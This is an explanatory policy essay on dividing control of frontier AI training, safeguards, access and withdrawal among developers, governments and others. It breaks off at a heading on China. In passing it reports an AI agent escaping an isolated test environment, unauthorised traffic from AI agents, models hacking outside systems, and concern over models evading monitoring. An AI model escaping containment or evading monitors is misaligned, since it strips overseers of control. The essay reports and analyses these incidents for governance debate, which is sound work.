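# Who should decide over frontier AI: dividing control of training, safeguards and access between companies, governments and others

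## The decisions at stake and who makes them now

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its day. It is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A company trains the model by adjusting these numbers as it processes enormous amounts of text, code and images in data centres full of specialised chips. The trained model can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. A company that trains such models is usually called a frontier developer, and the leading ones, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are all American.

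A model that can find security holes for a bank can also find them for a thief. So somebody has to choose what to train, which safeguards to add, who may use the model and when to withdraw it. American developers have made most of these choices themselves. In 2026 the US government began to make some of them instead, largely by improvisation, and people now dispute who should make them.

Lawmakers need a more precise threshold than "near the highest capability". The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a transparency act for frontier developers, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Our World in Data puts the largest training run with a known estimate, that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at a little over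 nine times the computation threshold. Computation is at best a rough guide to what a model can do, and the federal government uses a different test. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark of cyber capability, so a model could be covered by the state act but not the federal order, or the reverse.

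### How few companies are involved

Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places when Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, relaunched its main index on 27 October. The leading model scored 58 and Google's best scored 50. By 18 November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had one model in the top three, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). On a strict count, then, three companies are at the frontier. A looser count adds xAI and Meta. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that these five developers probably have the most computing power.

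Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them, trail the leading proprietary models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by looking back to the first publicly available proprietary model that reached an open model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

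Other measures give different gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, but six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 3 points to 12 with the October version, perhaps because that version relies more on private test questions. All of these figures are based on public releases, and developers may have had equally strong models internally for some time before. Still, they suggest that a capability stays with the few companies that had it first for roughly three to seven months.

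### Six kinds of right

People who want governments or companies to "decide" about AI often mean different powers. Strictly, deciding means making the choice, as a developer's management does when it sets a release date. A right to be informed only entitles its holder to be told what others chose or found. A right to test gives access to the model itself, so the tester doesn't have to take the developer's word for what it can do. A veto lets its holder stop a decision but not replace it with another, which requires an override. A right of appeal lets the losing side take the matter to a third party who can reverse the decision.

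The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 was about the last few of these decisions. Anthropic in effect claimed a veto over two uses of its models, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly pushed back, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts.

Some of these rights are much easier to share than others. Any number of people can be informed about a model, and several can test it. Several can also hold vetoes, though each additional veto increases the chance of blocking something harmless. Overrides are harder to share. If two bodies can each override the other on the same decision, it is unclear who has the last word, and they will have to settle that during a crisis.

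### One model from training to withdrawal

Suppose a large American developer wants to build a new model, M. Its executives can decide to train it without outside approval. The California act imposes duties concerning the company's published safety framework, internal use, release and incidents, but it doesn't require a separate report when a training run starts. A 2023 Biden administration order had required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. The 2026 order in the Federal Register only invites them to ask, while a model is still in development, whether it will count as covered. If the developer rents its computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, the owner of that computing power is the outsider with the most direct control over the run. Five technology companies own 71% of the world's supply by Epoch AI's count, and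 one of them, Google, also competes with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The developer also chooses M's safeguards, meaning what M will refuse to do, how the company monitors users and what checks it makes on accounts. California requires the developer to publish a framework with its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its planned mitigations and its use of outside assessors, and then to comply with it. The state can enforce the framework and penalise false statements about it, but the company sets the thresholds and no official has to approve them beforehand.

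The company may then use M internally for some time before anyone outside sees it. California's definition of deployment covers only making a model available to third parties, so the public report on M is not yet due. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks this stage deserves far more attention. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, she argued that commercial pressure will rush any test required before a launch, and that people can misuse or steal a model that was never released. She wants the strongest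 models inside each company assessed regularly, perhaps every quarter, regardless of launch dates.

Early access follows, in which selected organisations use M before the public does. This stage can matter a good deal. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a leading index while only selected users had it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Under the federal order, a developer may give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before these trusted partners receive it, and may choose the partners together with officials. Both steps are formally voluntary, but the Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe officials now expect them. Under California law, giving partners M to use counts as deployment and makes the public report due, but giving it to them mainly to evaluate does not.

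The developer also sets the date of general release. By then it must have published M's intended uses, any restrictions, summaries of its risk assessments and how much outside evaluators took part. The federal order expressly does not authorise any licensing or preclearance requirement. A Chinese developer would instead be subject to China's filing and registration rules for models.

The last decision is whether to withdraw a model. The developer can do this alone by switching off access, unless it has published the weights. After a critical safety incident, the developer has 15 days to tell California, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A government may also force a withdrawal. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos models offline, on grounds that the company disputes.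 A developer in that position would have to appeal under some law other than Executive Order 14409, which creates no enforceable rights against the government.

The table sets out the position for a model like M, with weights that stay in the developer's hands.

| Decision | Developer | Independent evaluator | Home government | Third country | Infrastructure operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Decides | No right | Advises if asked | No right over a run abroad | Can refuse to supply computing power, within its contracts |
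| Set safeguards | Decides, then must keep to its published framework | Tests if invited | California is informed and can enforce the framework | Can set conditions for its own market | No general right |
| Use internally | Decides | Tests if invited | California is informed in confidence | No right | Supplies the computing power |
| Give early access | Decides | Tests if invited | Tests for up to 30 days if the developer agrees | Depends on the choice of partners | May host the model |
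| Release | Decides | Can warn | Is informed; no formal veto | Can restrict use at home | Can decline to host |
| Withdraw | Decides | Can warn | Has overridden a developer through export controls | Can ban use at home; cannot restore access | Can stop hosting; can alert officials |

### "Who Can Say No?"

Of those who examine the model, the evaluator has the weakest powers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) starts from much the same observation. It describes a chain that runs across borders from the model to the computing power, the application and its use, with no organisation holding all of it. Different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and no structure connects them. The paper defines control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and halt or limit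 the action in time to make a difference, and who must answer for failing to do so. A right to be informed or to test falls far short of that definition.

They would ask everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses these systems the same questions. Who inside the organisation can stop a training run, a release or an AI agent that is already running, and which named person answers for letting it go ahead? Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An acceptable answer includes a named owner, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stopping procedure that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. Admitting that nobody has ever used or tested one in this way is also acceptable.

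In practice, developers would publish who holds which power, a register of decisions, how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. Makers of open-weight models could record the same decisions and times, but once the weights are public, no one company controls the model's use, so an outside supervisor could not oversee it from inside a company. Governments and armed forces would publicly acknowledge that they keep registers, though the contents might be secret, and legislatures could tie funding to them. Investors would question the companies they own. A hospital or a bank would name someone able to overrule the system and count how often that person did.

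Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for publication at first, because one company can do it next week without anyone else's agreement. Publication would leave every decision with whoever makes it now. An outside supervisor would gain the power to halt a large training run or a risky release only later, by contract and eventually by statute. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract binds only those who sign it. Their evidence on how quickly checking happens is a single case at OpenAI, where engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 and understood its wider significance in July. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

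The paper's claim that an outsider can warn but "cannot stop anything" fits evaluators well, but it has fit governments less well since June, when officials did stop something, with no settled rule about what evidence would justify it. On that point the paper is more useful than the claim suggests, because it lists what a power to stop would need: a standard of evidence, a limit on how long the stop lasts, a fast appeal and a published reason for every override.

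### Two fears

Most positions in this debate come from one of two fears. The first is that a handful of unchecked companies with enormous commercial incentives will make choices for everybody else. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that wants government to have the authority, told Axios that a sport has to separate the referee from the players. The second fear is that unchecked officials will make momentous decisions about the strongest models in secret and with little public approval, and that they may want those models for surveillance or war.

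The obvious remedy for either fear tends to worsen the other. Taking away a developer's right to refuse a military use removes a check on the government, while taking away the government's power to halt a release returns the decision to a company that earns money by releasing. Companies' own actions can also support the government's case. The Cairo Review observes that when Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public as too dangerous, it conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

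Transferring some rights involves a harsher trade-off than transferring others. A duty to report, or to let outsiders test, constrains a developer without giving any official the power to shut a model down. An override is also less worrying if there is a real way to appeal it. Power can also shift to parties that neither camp had in mind. According to Axios' sources, Amazon raised the concerns with US officials before the June withdrawal. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic, and by December it had its own competing open-weight model.

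Customers can also decide to switch models. The Cairo Review argues that whenever Washington gains more leverage over American models, open models, especially Chinese ones, become more attractive to users who worry about being cut off. On Raschka's figures, a customer who switches to Kimi gives up about three months of progress but gets a model that nobody can withdraw.

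## The case for leaving the decisions with developers

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. Their staff have the training data, internal test results and months of experience with earlier versions, while an outsider mostly sees what the company chooses to share. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on what developers do with that knowledge. Whether a criminal can use a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how it tests them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends partly on how carefully the developer trains it and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Developers face many of these choices during training, long before an official would have anything to review.

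Developers can also act quickly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours, without a hearing or a new regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from an isolated test environment. This speed helps only once the company understands the problem. In the earlier OpenAI case that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, engineers took about two months after noticing the unauthorised traffic to understand what it meant.

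Competition might achieve some of what regulation would. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A customer whom Anthropic turns away can try Google, but one whom the government cuts off from every American model has far fewer alternatives. Amodei adds a mechanism he calls the Race to the Top. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

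Courts are another check, since people harmed by a model can sue its developer. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every safety statute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own. One reason is that courts award damages after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

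Finally, a private company can refuse when a government asks it to help with abuses, as Anthropic says it did over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company that needed government approval for every release would find it much harder to keep refusing.

The companies don't claim that they should decide alone forever. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, says that third parties should probably judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for democratic processes to settle choices of this kind. The more defensible version of the case is therefore that developers should decide, and bind themselves with public commitments, until some outside body has the knowledge and speed to do better.

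### How a developer can bind itself

The main instrument is a published safety framework. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, built on if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as useful help with biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before the next level. To stop a release under such a framework, staff would test the model, find that it had crossed a threshold, and report that the matching safeguards weren't ready.

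The policy had some effect. In announcing its third version, Anthropic (2026) says the framework pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons content, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California, New York and the EU later began to require published frameworks by law. This assessment of the policy's effect is Anthropic's own, but the timing supports it. The weakness is that the same company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can amend the text. Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and three further versions by the end of May.

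A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, so it can stop a release if it learns of a danger in time and is willing to act. Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. The 2026 policy gives both bodies a right to see the company's safety roadmap, but to block a particular model, the trust would have to work through the directors it had chosen, which is slow compared with a launch schedule. A board's formal power can also be weaker in practice. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within a week, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

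The third instrument is staged access. The developer can stop at the first selected users if they find the model too dangerous or if the safeguards fail. Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it announced a model for selected partners and said it had no plans to release it generally.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to partners in a new programme called Project Glasswing (Willison, 2026). The company said it limited access because Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the software industry needed time to prepare before such abilities spread. Partners would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

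WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud division; the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic then invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

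This is probably the best example of what a developer's discretion can achieve. Anthropic had the evidence first and had no statute to follow, and it gave up the revenue from a general release to let defenders start early. But by choosing whom to invite, it also decided whose software would be safer first. All eleven named partners, including Anthropic's rival Google and its supplier Amazon, are American. A foreign bank would benefit when Microsoft fixed a hole in Windows, but it couldn't run the model on its own code unless Anthropic invited it.

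Anthropic didn't keep sole control of the list for long. After the June export controls took Mythos 5 offline, the company restored it to a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The later Mythos 5.1 also went only to a small number of vetted organisations.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The same discretion let Anthropic loosen its own commitments. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's earlier policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic replaced that pledge on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.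 It publishes safety goals and grades itself on them, but the goals are "not hard commitments". It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outsiders review in some circumstances.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It also pointed to requirements that no company could meet alone, such as protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers.

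Its other reason is more damaging to the claim that developers know best. Even with full access to its own models, Anthropic had found that it often couldn't tell whether one had crossed a threshold, which its framework required it to do. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, stronger models were available. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases as a precaution.

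Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the change as avoiding "tying [ourselves] to the mast". As critics pointed out, a commitment is meant to bind the company that makes it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything. That second conclusion goes too far, given the safeguards that Anthropic did build. But the episode does show that a developer can drop a voluntary pledge just as it is about to become burdensome.

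### Six weeks and fourteen days

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down on its own. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company delayed it to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into stronger ones. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's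 stock market debut.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model to estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The delay holds back one pretraining run while the company's research continues. The two assessments are compatible, because Anthropic can lose a good part of its lead to a delay that barely changes when the world gets dangerous AI.

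The 14-day wait looks more useful, though it sounds smaller. If Anthropic kept it up while AI drives its own progress, Lifland's group expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide distributions, so comparing the measures is more informative than any single figure.

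Outsiders also had trouble telling how real the pause was. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key passage of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and moved its computing power to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter pointed to further sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety work. Readers can't settle this from the announcement, though evaluators embedded in the company might be able to.

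### The White House Accord

One developer's restraint does little if its competitors carry on, so the next step is for developers to make joint commitments. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page, deliberately light-touch document. The document provides for four layers of checks, among them evaluation by outsiders and independent oversight at board level, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Altman has since said that the signatories also agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety.

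President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which suggests that nobody could enforce it in court. Basu describes no deadline, no penalty and no one with the power to stop a training run or a release. Board oversight could amount to a veto, but only inside each company and only if its board chose to use it. The signatories also don't include Amazon or any Chinese developer.

The participants disagreed about what they had signed. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

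### A limit measured in perplexity

Two months later, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI made a more specific proposal. They wrote that developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

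Their measure came from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. A model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability p to the token that comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. If a model gives the correct tokens in a two-token text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as though it had been guessing among four equally likely options each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so developers would set a floor and agree not to train a model below it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

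Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, which helps its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

The first is that loss measures only pretraining. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success. This can make the model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model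 first.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game the measure by changing how they train in ways that worsen the number without making the model worse. He expects a limit on pretraining alone to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another worry in Anthropic's reply, that developers could use the wait to find better ways to train.

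Independent analysts mostly accept these problems without rejecting the idea. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe one way to game the measure. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, though perhaps not subtler ones. The three analysts also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods and save them, allowing a sudden jump in capability if the limit were loosened or broken. They still favour a limit, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates it.

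Some evidence on how much a limit would slow progress comes from open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast over time as the best open-weight models did, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially once companies had a strong reason to put everything into the later stages of training. OpenAI's history gives some grounds for doubt too. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that its pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models became far more capable. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would slow progress more now than it would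 have then.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These seem like the right things to measure, but they don't fill the larger gap Constantin identifies in OpenAI's proposal. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

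### The critics and the replies

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, argues that commercial ambition wins when it conflicts with restraint, whatever an executive believes. He doesn't accuse Amodei of insincerity, but he argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Banks accept resident supervisors because the law requires it, and monitors without legal backing tend to fail, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did when it failed to check Enron. Karpf also observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public.

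Mowshowitz objects to the Race to the Top itself. He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead on safety, which pushes its rivals to race to superintelligence and compete on safety too. He considers this a bad trade-off because he finds even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate".

Amodei had anticipated some of this. He writes that the Race to the Top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He concedes a "real tension", since being ahead makes the company's example more powerful but also speeds up the field. OpenAI can point to its September pause, which it says did real harm to its competitive position, and to Altman's decision to delay the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at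 least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

Karpf is too sweeping if he means that companies never make sacrifices. Glasswing and the pauses were sacrifices, and Anthropic announced its training delay after he wrote. But the companies chose the size of each sacrifice and could end it when they liked. The argument that developers should decide because they know more has a similar problem. Basu notes that on the day of the Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People inside the company had the relevant knowledge, as the case for developers predicts, but it didn't change the decision.

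Lifland expects contested judgement calls and "many huge problems" when governments decide to block models, but he would still rather have governments decide than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work on the public's behalf.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Even companies that wanted to slow down together might not be allowed to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the United States, the main antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually rule against agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint promise not to train models beyond a certain strength looks similar.

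Good intentions may not protect an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and courts couldn't reopen the question. The President's approval wouldn't necessarily protect a deal made under the Accord either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court held that oil companies weren't immune just because officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

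Some kinds of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. Competitors can usually share safety research and develop technical standards, as long as they don't use these as a cover for restricting output. A company can also adopt a limit independently, even if others adopt the same one, because violating the statute requires an agreement. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan in roughly this way, with each developer individually adopting common limits, whereas Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on them. But each company can also drop a limit it adopted on its own, as Anthropic did in February. For a limit that binds them all, the companies would probably need Congress to impose it or to exempt their agreement from antitrust law, and they may lawfully lobby together for either.

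## The case for giving the national government the last word

Supporters of government control want more than a law that limits every developer. They argue that when a choice about a model could put the whole country at risk, its elected officials should have the last word, even when the developer disagrees.

Much of the case is about legitimacy. Voters can remove a president but not OpenAI's Sam Altman or Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and most of the people whom a dangerous release would harm have no say in either company. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites research suggesting that democratic governments outperform most authoritarian ones because voters can punish them for doing badly. Secrecy weakens this check because voters can't punish officials for decisions they never hear about.

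Secret intelligence is another reason to give the national government the last word, because an agency may learn that a foreign state has stolen a model, or plans to attack with one, before the developer suspects anything. After the June export order against Anthropic, the Cairo Review considered whether officials had classified evidence that Chinese actors had gained some access to Mythos, but thought this unlikely to have been the main reason for the order. Such evidence would have told officials something important that Anthropic might not have known, but even if they had none, the possibility that they did made their decision harder to challenge.

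Governments are also responsible for defence. If a foreign state used a stolen model to attack the power grid, the president, not a company, would have to respond. The security argument is hard for developers to dismiss because Anthropic has said that no company acting alone can protect its weights against the most capable state hackers. A government can help by warning of specific attacks, vetting staff and threatening retaliation. But a developer could accept all of that help and still choose its own release dates, so the argument supports government protection more directly than government control.

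### No veto for a supplier

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued more narrowly that a company selling to the military shouldn't decide how the military uses what it buys. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei he wouldn't let any company dictate the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses. Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* reports that the military sees a model like any other weapon or technology it buys. One official wanted models "free from ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

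Congress passes laws on surveillance and weapons, courts interpret them, and an elected president commands the armed forces. Supporters of giving the government the last word argue that a supplier that forbids a use the law allows adds a rule nobody voted for. A commander also needs to know that a system will work in a crisis without the supplier's approval.

But a company's refusal to supply something becomes a veto only when no competitor can do the job. Although the Pentagon already offered its staff a version of Google's Gemini and was adding xAI's Grok, Anthropic's refusal had force because, in February 2026, Claude was the only AI model the military used for its most sensitive work. A government can therefore avoid most such vetoes by keeping several suppliers.

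### Which decisions each step transfers

The Cairo Review argues that the term "nationalization" can obscure what is at stake, and distinguishes between custody, release authority, access controls and ultimate decision rights. A government has custody if it holds the weights and the machines that store them. Release authority lets it decide whether and when a model goes public, and access controls let it decide who may use the model. A government can acquire these powers separately, and usually gains part of one long before it has them all.

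The government's mildest option is to set terms as a customer. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy on 9 January that requires contracts to permit any lawful use. This lets the military, rather than the supplier, decide which lawful uses are permitted, but only for the models it buys. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the strategy, points out that the clause also makes the government responsible for managing the risks. Yet the strategy also treats testing and evaluation as obstacles that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive, so the military would take over risk management while making it easier to skip the tests that reveal risks. A supplier that rejects the terms can lose other military business too. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in September, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court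 upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Testing agreements give the government information but no power to decide. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to voluntary tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, and Google, Microsoft and xAI later joined them. Officials could also get information without an agreement. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a scenario in which a couple of officials visit each leading company and unofficially ask to follow its progress. The company would probably agree, knowing that they could later invoke export laws or stronger measures.

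Export controls give the government part of the decision about who gets access. Formally, they let it decide which foreign countries and people may receive a technology, but in practice they can also affect domestic customers, as they did in June 2026.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further by letting the president require companies to put government orders ahead of others. When computing power is scarce, the government could use such an order to decide whom a developer serves first. The Biden administration's 2023 reporting order relied on the act. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, though lawyers disagree about how far the government could use it to change what a model will do.

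### Soft nationalisation and ownership

A government can combine these steps with others, such as placing permanent officials inside a developer, requiring approval for the largest training runs, vetting researchers or choosing some of the directors. Soft nationalisation is this gradual growth of state control over a company that its shareholders still own. The decisions that pass to the government depend on which steps it combines. It might gain authority over releases and much of the control over access, while the company keeps custody, its profits and the everyday work.

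The argument for expecting the government to control AI companies without owning them is that security officials care mostly about cyberattacks, weapons and keeping the technology from rivals. They can address these concerns without buying companies worth over a trillion dollars, fighting the lawsuits or giving up the competition that helped put American developers ahead. So they will probably add controls as their worries grow, and take ownership only if the controls fail. A critic could reply that this treats AI as an ordinary industry. A government that believed superintelligence was close might find a way around the cost and the lawsuits, or impose controls so complete that ownership hardly mattered.

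The Cairo Review argues that soft nationalisation is already under way in the United States. It expects officials to begin with reports and tests, then set conditions on training runs and releases, and later build the models into classified work with priority access to chips and power. Seizure would become a serious option only if the government found these measures inadequate or a crisis struck. The triggers it lists include a model with widely recognised dangerous abilities, a big training run that officials learn about too late, a Chinese breakthrough, and military dependence. Dependence is an awkward trigger because the government creates it through its own purchases, and the Pentagon strengthens its case for controlling a model by building more on it.

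A minority stake in an AI developer would give the government only part of the profits and perhaps some influence. The US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 without getting a board seat, and in June 2026 President Trump showed interest in public stakes in leading AI developers. If the government owned a majority, it could usually replace the directors and, through them, make any decision about a model.

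### How China steers its developers

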